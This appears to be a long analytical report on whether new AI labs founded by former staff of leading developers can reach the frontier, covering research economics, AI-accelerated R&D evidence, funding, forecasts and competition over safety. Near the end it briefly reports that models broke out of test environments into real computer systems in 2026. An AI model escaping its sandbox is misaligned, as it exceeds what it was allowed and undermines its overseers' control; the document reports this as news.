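In the production function, Whitfill and Wu write total research labour as the number of human researchers plus the number of AI researchers that a lab's compute can run. A lab with more compute can therefore add more research labour, the input on which new labs had hoped to compete. New labs can also rent agents. At $2,400 each per day for 250 working days, 50 researchers would cost $30 million a year, only 1.5% of a $2 billion round. But new labs would be renting released models, while the leading labs can use their newest models before release.

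METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence on whether this extra labour speeds up progress. METR, which evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

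*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the current acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI assistance. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when other labs' models are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't retrace METR's reasoning.

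A near doubling is compatible with almost any σ. Even with σ = 0.5 and a = 0.5, a huge increase in labour could nearly double output on unchanged compute. But if Anthropic reached four times its old pace without a matching increase in compute for experiments, that would rule out this pessimistic case. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which is mild evidence against a low σ.

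The same number matters for FutureSearch's argument that self-improving AI will put the leading labs too far ahead for rivals to catch up. Progress can accelerate itself in this way only if doubling the research effort more than doubles the efficiency of the AI doing the research. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* calculates that if σ is 1 and compute supplies about two-thirds of research effort, the returns to adding AI labour alone fall to roughly a third, which is below that threshold. Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is below 1, a fixed stock of chips eventually caps the research effort. Growth could then explode only if ideas became easier to find as algorithms improved, which they consider fairly implausible.

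A low σ would thus slow a runaway leader, but it would also limit a lab with 1% of the leader's compute to about 2% of the leader's output.

### Choosing the experiments

Researchers supply hours of work, but they also decide which experiments to run, and good decisions get more out of each chip. In the formula, this judgement multiplies C instead of adding to L. For the lab with 1% of the leader's compute and σ = 0.5, doubling the research staff raised output by 0.5%. Choosing experiments well enough that each hour of compute does the work of 2.3 hours would raise it by about 127%. Exceptional people could therefore be very valuable to a lab short of chips, even if adding ordinary research labour there achieves almost nothing.

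TasteVal measures this skill. Jaffe and Sherburn gave AI models and 24 human experts eight AI research problems, such as selecting training data or fine-tuning a model. Each participant proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI coding agent did all the programming. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on a single Nvidia H100 chip. If a model needed 20 hours to reach a score that the best expert reached in 40, its compute multiplier was 2.

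The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Among frontier models, the multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of the models' final results has doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of speeding up. Recent models reach an expert's result much sooner, but the margin by which they beat it is growing more slowly.

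The test also provides some direct evidence that thinking can replace compute. When Jaffe and Sherburn made an older model, Opus 5.0, think more between experiments, it used compute 1.38 times as efficiently and cost 53% more. The confidence interval for the efficiency figure is 0.86 to 2.18, so the true gain could be zero.

These results may mean that good judgement in choosing experiments is becoming less scarce. If a model can outdo the best of several experts for a few hundred dollars, a lab has less reason to pay millions for the same skill, and a rival gains less by hiring the person who has it. The Rundown AI reports that in a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. The question was hypothetical, but the answers suggest that many researchers already consider a good part of their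 team replaceable.

The other interpretation is that the few people who direct many agents become more valuable. In October, OpenAI's agents ran for 5.7 workdays per researcher per day. If a researcher chooses a problem that makes the work 10% more useful, that gain now applies to nearly seven workdays each day, including her own, instead of one.

This second reading depends on people staying better than models at choosing problems. TasteVal does not test this, because it gave every participant the problem and a quick, reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although the drop was not statistically significant with so few tasks. The strongest human participants also repeated experiments to find out whether a small improvement was luck, which the models rarely did.

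None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component that was new to the literature. None of the experts' submissions did either, so this is limited evidence that human researchers are better. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent something and make it work.

Other tests come closer to the choice of problem, and people still do better on them:

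- Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models to pick the better of two AI safety research proposals. The best model agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50% and other researchers agreed an estimated 77% of the time.
- Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, had models write proposals from the research literature as it stood in 2025 and compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches.
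- Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that in political science the newest models designed better studies than a leading scholar's published work, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

The first two tests give higher scores for agreeing with human researchers, so a model with an excellent but unfashionable idea would score badly. This objection applies less to Hall and Myers' result, but their field is very different from AI research.

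Together, the results favour the first reading for people who mainly design and run experiments, and the second for those who decide what a lab should work on. OpenAI's September report fits this division, since people still set the company's research priorities and high-level planning made up a very small fraction of what its agents wrote. For a new lab, this makes a founder with unusually good ideas more valuable and a large research staff less necessary. It also makes the lab more fragile, because more of its value depends on one or two people who could leave.

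The division may not last. OpenAI's researchers looked at a sample of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and credited people with them, but said that the company's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. One of the researchers had "no confidence" that their own advantage in coming up with ideas would survive.

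## What the new labs have achieved

A new lab's sales revenue and the rank of its best model show how much it has achieved. Anthropic is at or near the top on both. No other lab founded by former OpenAI staff is close on either, though most of them are less than two years old.

### How Anthropic reached the frontier

Dario Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI at the end of 2020 because they disagreed with its direction, especially on safety. Amodei has since explained that the group believed models would keep improving as they got more compute, but that scale alone would not make them safe. OpenAI shared the first belief, but the group evidently doubted that it took the second seriously enough.

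They incorporated Anthropic in January 2021. Tom Brown had led the engineering of GPT-3, the 2020 model that ChatGPT descends from. Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish had worked out scaling laws, formulas that predict how much a model improves as its size, data and compute grow. Chris Olah had studied what happens inside trained networks, Jack Clark had run OpenAI's policy work, and Daniela Amodei had managed people as well as safety and policy. Five of the seven founders were among the GPT-3 paper's 31 authors. So the group had already worked together to plan a large training run, predict its result from small ones and carry it out.

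Anthropic finished training the first version of Claude in the summer of 2022, about eighteen months after its founding. It held the model back, citing the need for more safety testing and the danger of starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT a few months later and won the consumer market. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. In March 2024, 38 months after Anthropic's founding, Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which people choose between two anonymous answers.

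Anthropic's run-rate revenue, which scales up recent sales to a full year, was about $1 billion at the start of 2025. According to Patience (2026), in *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, it reached $9 billion by the end of that year and $47 billion in late May 2026. Patience attributes the growth mainly to business customers and to Claude Code, an agent that writes and edits software.

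The audited and filed figures show much the same pattern. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026). Revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.24 billion, according to CNBC figures quoted in *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026). Quarterly growth has slowed, however, from about 150% in the second quarter to less than 50% in the third.

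The filing also showed a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of that came from an accounting adjustment. Anthropic had borrowed money through notes that convert into shares. As its shares became more valuable, so did the notes, and accounting rules required it to record that increase as a loss. The operating loss, which excludes the adjustment, was $693 million. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, so most of the investors' money arrived after the lab had already succeeded. The $10 billion difference understates what Anthropic spent to reach the frontier, because sales paid for much of its spending.

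In December 2025, when Anthropic was valued at $183 billion, Amodei told Fortune (2026) that its revenue might well pass OpenAI's within a year. By late May 2026 investors had valued Anthropic at $965 billion. On 18 November it priced its shares at $83 for a stock-market listing that valued it at about $1.5 trillion, above OpenAI's latest target of $1.25 trillion for its own valuation. Anthropic sold 980 million shares, and its underwriters then used an option to buy more. The listing and a $26 billion private sale to Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and four other technology companies raised a total of $119.5 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026).

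Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed that day at $97.17, valuing the company at roughly $1.75 trillion (ABC News, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). They fell as low as $73.85 the following week, below the offer price, but closed at $106.45 on 30 November (AiSeek, *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing*, 2026). On 3 December they reached $122.14 during trading, for a value of nearly $2.2 trillion (ABC Bourse, *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%*, 2026). That value is about 32 times annualized third-quarter revenue, so buyers are paying for a great deal of growth that has not happened yet.

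Anthropic's models partly justify that confidence. In late November 2026, its Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra held the top two places on Artificial Analysis's index.

### What Anthropic had that later labs lack

Training was far cheaper in 2021. A common estimate puts the cost of GPT-3's training compute at about $5 million, so Anthropic's first $124 million would have paid for about 25 such runs. Thinking Machines' seed round was sixteen times as large, but it would cover only a handful of the largest training runs of 2026.

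Anthropic also had few rivals at first. ChatGPT did not yet exist, hardly any businesses were buying language models, and Google had not made chatbots a priority. Anthropic could spend two years on research without losing customers to competitors. It probably lost the consumer market by holding Claude back in 2022, but it still had time to win business customers. A lab that held a model back for eight months now would face much faster competition, since Google alone put out four models in seven weeks.

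The founders' knowledge was also rarer, because very few people outside OpenAI had trained anything like GPT-3 at the time. A newcomer today can download high-quality Chinese models and read how their developers built them. That makes it easier to build a good model, but it also means a good model is less likely to stand out.

An early start was not enough, though. Former Google researchers founded Character.AI in 2021, and two more labs with well-known founders, Inflection and Adept, followed in 2022. They benefited from the same low training costs and lack of competitors. By mid-2023 Inflection had raised about $1.5 billion, roughly as much as Anthropic. By the end of August 2024, all three had lost their leaders to larger companies.

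Part of the difference was probably commercial. In March 2024 Inflection announced a model that it said came close to GPT-4, but it had built its business around Pi, a friendly chatbot that earned very little. Anthropic sold its models to companies, which paid by the word, and they sold especially well to programmers. Anthropic also kept all seven of its founders, who still share control, with 50.1% of the votes on shareholder matters, while Thinking Machines lost three of its six co-founders within a year of launching. With only one success to examine, it is hard to tell how much of this was good judgement and how much was luck.

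### Thinking Machines, Safe Superintelligence and Reflection

Thinking Machines has released more than any other OpenAI spin-out of the last three years. Its first product, Tinker, appeared in October 2025 and lets customers fine-tune open-weight models, which means continuing a model's training on their own examples. Customers write the training instructions and Thinking Machines runs the job on its chips, so customers don't need a data centre or the engineers to run one. Most of the models Tinker offers come from other developers, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Nvidia and OpenAI.

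Inkling, the lab's first large model, came out on 15 July 2026, and anyone may download its weights. It has 975 billion parameters but uses only some of them for each piece of text, a design called a mixture of experts. It scored 41 on Artificial Analysis's index at its debut, ranking thirteenth of roughly a hundred models. It was the strongest open-weight model from outside China, ahead of those from Nvidia, Google and Mistral, but it trailed several Chinese ones.

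Murati's team took seventeen months to get from launch to Inkling, about as long as Anthropic took to train the first Claude. Unlike Inkling, Claude was probably among the best models in the world when Anthropic finished it, although nobody outside the company could test it then. Inkling took its architecture from DeepSeek-V3 and some of its post-training data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. So a lab led by OpenAI's former technology chief relied partly on Chinese labs' published work, another sign that know-how from OpenAI is less decisive than the size of her seed round suggested.

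The lab's later releases have been small models. Inkling Small, distilled from the full model and released two weeks after it, has 276 billion parameters and performs similarly to the original. Inkling 2 Mini, released in November 2026, can run on a laptop. It is a looped transformer, which passes data through the same layers several times to get more computation from fewer parameters. On tests of programming and software tool use, it rivals much larger models. This is a technical achievement, and it is commercially useful because some customers want to keep their data on their own machines. But it is not a frontier model, and a small model's efficiency is only weak evidence of what the same team could do with a gigawatt of chips. FutureSearch thinks Thinking Machines is the most likely of the labs it studied to become a great business without ever leading the field.

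Safe Superintelligence, by contrast, is not known to have released any model in two and a half years. It planned this from the start, describing its approach as a "straight shot" at superintelligence, free from product cycles and commercial pressure. Outsiders can therefore judge almost nothing about its research from the lack of a product. The only public sign of how the research is going is Nvidia's decision to invest.

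Reflection AI is a useful comparison because none of its founders came from OpenAI. It released its first open-weight model, Beam 1.0, on 16 October 2026. By then Artificial Analysis had changed the scale of its index. On the new scale, Beam scored 30, Inkling scores about 25, and the fifth-best model scored 54. Beam's small lead over Inkling means little because Beam is three months newer. It is more significant that both trail the fifth-best model by more than 20 points.

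Several other spin-outs are hard to compare with these three. Periodic Labs and Warp Sciences work on materials, physics and drugs, where a good result takes years to confirm and would not appear on a ranking of language models.

### Two comparisons from 2023

Mistral and xAI both started in 2023, after ChatGPT, and so without Anthropic's early advantage.

Three French researchers, one from DeepMind and two from Meta, founded Mistral in Paris that April. They released a small open-weight model within five months and have published dozens since. The largest, Mistral Large 4 of October 2026, has a trillion parameters. Mistral's models have seldom ranked with the very best, but it employs over 1,000 people and sells to European companies and governments that would rather not depend on American suppliers. The Financial Times estimated its value at €240 million in June 2023, and by September 2026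 it was worth €21 billion. An early investor could lose half their stake to dilution and still have more than 40 times their money. So a lab can earn its first backers large returns without reaching the frontier, provided they invested at a low valuation. Investors who bought into labs with no product at valuations of $12 billion or $30 billion would need those labs to become worth far more to get the same return.

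Musk took a more expensive approach with xAI, spending many billions of dollars. He hired researchers from DeepMind, Google and OpenAI, and built what was then one of the world's largest AI data centres in Memphis. In July 2025, about two years after xAI's launch, Grok 4 took first place on Artificial Analysis's index. Musk has since made xAI part of SpaceX, and by November 2026 other companies held the top three places on the index. xAI is the best evidence that a lab founded after ChatGPT can catch up, but few founders can spend as much as Musk.

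### The labs that larger companies emptied

In 2024 three labs stopped trying to compete at the frontier and made licence-and-hire deals with large companies. Typically, the large company offers jobs to the founders and the staff it most wants, and pays the start-up for a licence to its technology. The licence is usually non-exclusive, so the start-up can keep using the technology. The start-up passes most of the money to its investors, who might otherwise try to stop a deal that takes away the people they had invested in. New managers then run the rest of the start-up.

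| Start-up and buyer | Date | Reported payment | Raised earlier | Who moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection, Microsoft | March 2024 | $650 million | $1.5 billion | Two of three founders and most of 70 staff |
| Adept, Amazon | June 2024 | About $330 million | About $415 million | Chief executive, other founders and most staff |
| Character.AI, Google | August 2024 | About $2.7 billion | About $190 million | Both founders and about 30 of 130 staff |

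David Luan, Adept's chief executive, was vice-president of engineering at OpenAI and then worked at Google before co-founding Adept to build agents that operate software.

Investors fared very differently in the three deals. Those who bought into Character.AI at a $1 billion valuation in 2023 reportedly received about two and a half times their money. Inflection used Microsoft's $650 million payment to reimburse its investors, but that was well under half of what they had put in. They could have recovered everything only if Inflection still had a lot of unspent cash or had received part of its funding in a form other than cash. Amazon's fee was about four-fifths of what Adept had raised. For investors in a lab that fails to reach the frontier, such a deal is therefore more like partial insurance than another way to profit.

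Employees who stay behind may do worse, because they hold shares in a company that has lost its leaders and often dropped its original plan. Inflection switched to selling AI to businesses, while Character.AI kept its popular chatbot service but stopped trying to train the largest models.

These deals drew regulators' attention because they let a buyer get much of what an acquisition would bring without buying the whole company. The buyer may then avoid the filing and waiting period that come with a large merger. Britain's CMA examined Microsoft's deal with Inflection and decided in September 2024 that hiring the team, together with its know-how and the licence, amounted to a merger it could review. It cleared the deal because Inflection was too small a competitor in Britain for its loss to matter much.

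Germany's competition authority also considered the deal a merger, but found that Inflection did too little business in Germany to give it jurisdiction. The European Commission dropped its own review after the EU's highest court limited its power to take cases that member states could not examine themselves. In the United States, the FTC reportedly looked into the Microsoft and Amazon deals, and the Justice Department into Google's. Neither agency had publicly challenged any of these deals by mid-2025.

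After the British decision, a company can no longer assume that hiring a team falls outside merger law. But the decision offers little protection to a lab like Safe Superintelligence. A lab without a product has no market share to lose, so an authority that wanted to block a deal would have to base its case on what the lab might have become.

### Thirteen labs and their outcomes

The table below covers labs founded since 2021, mostly by people from leading AI developers, that set out to build general-purpose models at or near the frontier or to overtake today's models with a different method. It leaves out some other recent labs from the funding table, such as Humans& and Flapping Airplanes, which would fit in the last row.

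| Outcome by December 2026 | Labs | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the frontier | Anthropic, xAI | 2 |
| Released weaker or smaller models | Mistral, Thinking Machines, Reflection AI | 3 |
| Lost their leaders in a licence-and-hire deal | Inflection, Adept, Character.AI | 3 |
| Too early to judge | Safe Superintelligence, Core Automation, Ineffable Intelligence, AMI Labs, Discovery Loop | 5 |

Some of these placements are debatable. Thinking Machines and Reflection are young and may move up. xAI reached the frontier and then became part of a larger company, though its founder controls that company.

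The six labs founded before 2024 are the fairest basis for a success rate because they have had time to succeed or fail. Two of them reached the frontier, but only Anthropic has become worth the $500 billion or more that the earlier valuation examples assumed for a success. That is a success rate of about 17%, well above the 6% to 12% chance that investors in Thinking Machines needed. But with so few labs, the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to over 60%. The 17% figure may also overstate a newer lab's chances, because it counts only labs that raised enough money to be remembered, and they started when catching up cost less.

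None of the seven labs founded since the start of 2024 has reached the frontier, but none has yet existed for the 38 months that Anthropic took to reach it. At that pace, Safe Superintelligence would do so in August 2027 and Thinking Machines in April 2028.

### Spin-outs in cars and semiconductors

Older industries offer many more cases. The economist Steven Klepper traced the origins of 725 companies that entered the American car industry between 1895 and 1966. The most successful early makers, including Olds, Ford, Cadillac and Buick, produced more spin-outs than weaker firms did. Their spin-outs also tended to outlast both those of weaker firms and newcomers whose founders had never worked in the industry. Klepper found a similar pattern among semiconductor companies, including Fairchild and its spin-outs.

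Consistent with this, Rajshree Agarwal and colleagues found that disk-drive makers spun out of companies with more technical and market knowledge had more of that knowledge themselves and were more likely to survive.

Better parent firms may produce better spin-outs because employees learn more there, or simply because those firms hire abler people who would have done well after leaving any firm. Which explanation is true hardly matters to an investor choosing between founders, but it matters a good deal to a would-be founder deciding whether to stay at OpenAI for another two years.

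Klepper also found that many spin-outs began with a disagreement. Ransom Olds left the company named after him in 1904, after falling out with its backers over what kind of car to build, and founded REO, which became a leading carmaker for a time. The Amodeis' departure from OpenAI fits this pattern well, and Sutskever's fits it more loosely.

This research supports backing people from OpenAI over founders with no experience at a leading lab. It helps much less in choosing among the thirteen labs, since nearly all of their founders came from OpenAI, Google, DeepMind or Meta. Anthropic and Thinking Machines both came out of OpenAI, for example, but their results so far are very different.

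Klepper's work on when firms enter a market is less encouraging for the newer labs. The United States had more than 250 car makers in 1909 and fewer than ten by the early 1940s. He argued that large firms could spread the cost of research over more sales, so they had reason to do more of it, and late entrants fell further behind. Having founders from a successful firm helped a late entrant but did not remove this disadvantage. The disadvantage is extreme in frontier AI, because only labs with large sales can pay for research out of revenue.

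The analogy with car makers has limits. Thinking Machines could download DeepSeek's model for free, which no car maker could do with a rival's engine. A change of technology can also undo a leader's advantage, as labs such as AMI and Ineffable hope will happen.

### Forecasts for the next decade

FutureSearch has forecast when six of these labs will first have a frontier model. A model counts as frontier if it ranks in the top five on a recognised index or, when the lab doesn't release its models, if press reports and independent experts credibly establish that it is of that class. FutureSearch also asked about each lab's compute, capital and senior recruits from the three leading labs. Each range below runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile, so FutureSearch sees a 10% chance of a result earlier or lower than the range and a 10% chance of one later or higher.

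| Lab | First frontier model | Capital raised by end of 2028 | Senior staff from leading labs, August 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | April 2031 (November 2027 to July 2039) | $12.5 billion ($8–34 billion) | 3 (2–7) |
| Reflection AI | October 2031 (June 2028 to never) | $7.6 billion ($3–18 billion) | 14 (2–31) |
| Thinking Machines | January 2032 (July 2028 to June 2041) | $8.8 billion ($2–25 billion) | 6 (3–12) |
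| Ineffable Intelligence | October 2036 (August 2029 to never) | $4.5 billion ($1.1–15 billion) | 7 (4–14) |
| Discovery Loop | January 2038 (June 2029 to never) | $6.5 billion ($0.8–30 billion) | 12 (6–26) |
| AMI Labs | June 2039 (September 2030 to never) | $2.6 billion ($1–9 billion) | 2 (0–5) |

In FutureSearch's median forecast, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines would each need almost seven years from their founding, about twice as long as Anthropic took. The early end of the range is 41 months for both, so FutureSearch gives each roughly a one-in-ten chance of matching Anthropic's pace. That chance is not negligible, but it is lower than a $30 billion valuation might suggest.

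The forecasts are judgements informed by each lab's resources and releases. FutureSearch explains in more detail how it would settle the questions than how it arrived at the numbers. Safe Superintelligence comes first because of its money and the Nvidia chips it is due to receive, even though only two of its staff can be publicly identified as former senior employees of the leading labs. Thinking Machines has the most compute on order but comes later because Inkling ranked thirteenth. Discovery Loop's date is so late partly because FutureSearch expects it to run its research on other companies' models, at least at first.

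The definition also makes the test harder than it may look, because the leading labs each release several models, and these can fill all five places on an index. A newcomer could build a model that almost matches the best and still not count. FutureSearch acknowledges that a ranking of language models is the wrong measure for AMI, and says that any success there would barely affect the answers to its questions.

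FutureSearch expects AI with superhuman abilities in about 2031, and thinks that OpenAI or Anthropic will build it before any of the six neolabs has "anything serious". If the leading labs progress more slowly than FutureSearch expects, the neolabs will probably reach the frontier earlier than it forecasts, because they will have less to catch up on. FutureSearch correctly predicted Anthropic's rise to the top in January 2026, but one correct prediction about a leading lab is weak evidence for dates in the late 2030s. The hiring forecasts can be checked in August 2027, three months before the earliest plausible date for a frontier model from Safe Superintelligence.

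## How new labs change competition and safety among the leaders

A new lab raises the leaders' costs long before it has a frontier model, because it competes with them for researchers, chips and investors' money. Customers benefit only later, if the lab builds a product good enough to replace OpenAI's or Google's.

### Counting the frontier labs

In May 2023, dschwarz, PeterWildeford and will_aldred (2023) asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus, *How many Frontier AI labs will there be on Dec 31, 2025?* Their definition of a frontier lab appears to depend on how much compute a lab has used for training. A related question on Manifold lists four frontier labs as of April 2023: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Meta, Yandex, Amazon and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face would have joined them with about ten times more training compute.

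In November 2025, weeks before Metaculus' *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement* (2023) closed, 67 forecasters estimated that the answer would be six, with a range of about five to eight.

A definition of a frontier lab based on compute can include labs whose models are not especially good. *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in a non-Democracy before 2026?* (PeterWildeford, 2023) resolved Yes on 6 September 2023, probably because an institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon 180B that day. Falcon was very large but well behind GPT-4. The equivalent question about China, *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in China before 2026?* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023), resolved Yes in May 2024.

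The number of leading companies is smaller and steadier when they are counted by the strength of their best model. There were roughly two leaders at the end of 2020, OpenAI and Google. Anthropic had become the third by March 2024, and xAI became the fourth when Grok 4 took first place in July 2025. In late November 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held the top three places on Artificial Analysis's index. A looser cut-off would add SpaceXAI, Meta and the best Chinese labs.

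Two of the three leading AI companies are OpenAI and Anthropic, which was founded by former OpenAI staff. If Anthropic's founders had stayed at OpenAI, businesses that wanted one of the strongest models might now have only OpenAI and Google to choose from.

Metaculus forecasters did not expect many new labs to join the leaders quickly. In a forecast linked from dschwarz and colleagues' page, they gave a 45% chance that two or three new labs would become leading labs within two years of their founding before 2030, and a 41% chance that at most one would.

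### Why leading companies invest in their former staff

On 5 August 2026 Google replaced Demis Hassabis with Koray Kavukcuoglu as head of Google DeepMind. Gemini's two remaining technical leads, Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals, quit the same day to found Discovery Loop, according to Constantin's *Google DeepMind shakeup* (2026). Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that Google would be "a founding investor and Cloud partner" of the new company and would work with it on a framework for machine-learning research. His message appears in Pichai and Hassabis' *The next chapter of our AI momentum*.

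Alphabet, Google's parent company, is supplying Discovery Loop's compute for at least the first year, according to the newsletter The AI Corner. Dean named Alphabet as one of six firms in the $1.2 billion seed round, alongside more than 200 individuals, but did not say how much Alphabet had paid.

The size of OpenAI's stake in Isara is also unknown. The Next Web called the investment "inexpensive insurance" in case software that coordinates many agents becomes important, but it treated the whole $94 million round as OpenAI's money, when OpenAI was only one of several investors. Isara has hired about a dozen researchers from Google, Meta and OpenAI, so OpenAI is helping to fund a company that recruits OpenAI's staff.

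Such an investor can gain information, because investors usually see a company's accounts and some hear about its research. OpenAI evidently values this kind of access, since Altman testified that it would cut off its own investors' access to confidential information if they took active stakes in competitors.

Alphabet also gains a cloud customer. Discovery Loop has run more than 5,000 automated cycles in which agents try to improve its models and infrastructure, and every cycle needs chips. If Discovery Loop spent half its seed round on Google Cloud, Google would receive $600 million, regardless of the size of Alphabet's stake.

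A third attraction is an early chance to buy the company. A shareholder already knows the team and can make an offer quickly, and some investment contracts include a right to match other bids. Neither OpenAI nor Alphabet has announced such a right. But Google has reason to want one after the $2.7 billion deal that brought Noam Shazeer back in 2024.

These investments may also encourage more people to leave. A researcher who expects her employer to back her start-up runs less risk by resigning, and so do the colleagues who go with her.

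Small stakes probably do little to soften competition. Suppose Alphabet owned 5% of Discovery Loop, and Google took a customer worth $100 million in profit from the lab. Alphabet's share of the loss would be $5 million, so it would still be $95 million better off. Google owns part of Anthropic and supplies it with chips, yet it released four models in seven weeks in autumn 2026, so it doesn't seem to be going easy on a rival.

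Dependence on an investor's chips could matter more. If Google supplies most of Discovery Loop's compute, Dean has a reason to avoid competing directly with Gemini, at least until he can get compute elsewhere.

### The case for a careful lab, and the case against

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) explains that Anthropic's founders wanted to prove that a company could build AI carefully and still succeed commercially. Rivals would then have to compete on safety too, in what he calls a "race to the top". He argues that refusing to build AI would deny people its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments.

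In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that when many companies can build powerful AI, the danger depends on how carefully each one trains and tests its models, and on whether it will hold a model back. He rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed probability of disaster. A safety-minded lab that trains the strongest models can also study them directly.

This argument works only if the other companies would have built the technology anyway, and if a new competitor doesn't make them go much faster.

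At its launch, Safe Superintelligence promised to develop capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, without releasing products along the way. A lab that works in private can't set an example for others. Unless Safe Superintelligence shares its methods, it has to reach superintelligence first for its caution to make much difference, whereas Anthropic can influence its rivals without getting there first.

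The critic Dave Karpf accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he points out that Anthropic is winning the race it warns about, and that it was preparing to list its shares while boasting of a $30 trillion potential market. He objects to letting the industry regulate itself, even if Amodei's concern is genuine.

Jacob Coxon made a similar criticism. He resigned on 8 September 2026 after three years in total working on pre-training at OpenAI and then Anthropic. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), he said the labs' safety work was inadequate under such competitive pressure, though he did not call it fake. He also said that researchers who saw the hazards carried on because they believed a rival would move faster if they stopped.

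A standard economic model of a contest gives a rough idea of how much pressure an entrant adds. Suppose n equally capable labs compete for a prize worth P, and each lab's chance of winning is its share of their total spending. Each lab then does best by spending P(n−1)/n², which makes the total P(n−1)/n. For a prize of $300 billion:

| Number of labs | Spending per lab | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
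| 2 | $75 billion | $150 billion |
| 3 | $67 billion | $200 billion |
| 4 | $56 billion | $225 billion |
| 8 | $33 billion | $263 billion |

The third lab raises total spending on the race by $50 billion and the fourth raises it by another $25 billion, even though each lab spends less than before. Weaker entrants add even less. If three equal labs are already competing, a fourth has no reason to enter if the same progress would cost it more than 1.5 times what it costs them.

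In this model, Anthropic added far more pressure than a small neolab does today. But the model assumes that labs act rationally, and a leading lab may speed up just out of fear of a famous founder. The model also leaves out safety work, which labs may cut to save time.

### Rules, releases and pauses

In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that required stronger safeguards as its models became more dangerous. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Some of the credit for these policies belongs to the evaluation group now called METR, which had been promoting the idea to several labs.

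These policies have since weakened under competition. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training whenever its safeguards fell behind, partly because it expected rivals to continue without it. This supports the critics, because Anthropic was founded to set the standard and loosened it for the reason they predicted.

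The evidence on legislation is more favourable to Anthropic. Amodei credits the company with helping to pass laws in California, New York and Illinois that require AI developers to disclose more about safety. He now wants binding rules that require tests for frontier models, as the Federal Aviation Administration does for aircraft. Lawmakers would probably have paid less attention to a safety-minded company with no frontier model.

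Such rules could also protect the leaders from new competitors. If the required tests cost $50 million, that would be 0.3% of Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 but 2.5% of Thinking Machines' entire seed round. This gives Anthropic a commercial reason to support the tests, though it doesn't make them a bad idea.

Anthropic has shown both restraint and haste in releasing models. It held back the first Claude in 2022, but this gained little time because OpenAI released ChatGPT a few months later. By early 2025, Anthropic was hurrying to finish Claude 3.7 Sonnet while competitors rushed out their own models.

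The pauses of 2026 were mostly narrow. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some evaluations to add monitoring and safeguards after their models broke out of test environments and into real computer systems that summer, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Anthropic also delayed pre-training for a recent model to allow for more security, according to a company spokesperson quoted in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026).

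Pausing one project doesn't necessarily slow a lab's research. OpenAI's researchers, for example, soon found other uses for most of the chips freed by the August restrictions on its Astra models.

Government action interrupted Anthropic's business more visibly. In June the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for about twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's too, according to Parekh's *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (2026).

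On 12 September Amodei called for the whole industry to improve its models more slowly. Parekh reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed by that night. Two days earlier, Jensen Huang, then the head of Nvidia, which sold chips to these companies, had spoken against slowing down. In *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, Cheng (2026) called the agreement a rare moment but noted that other pressures to speed up remained.

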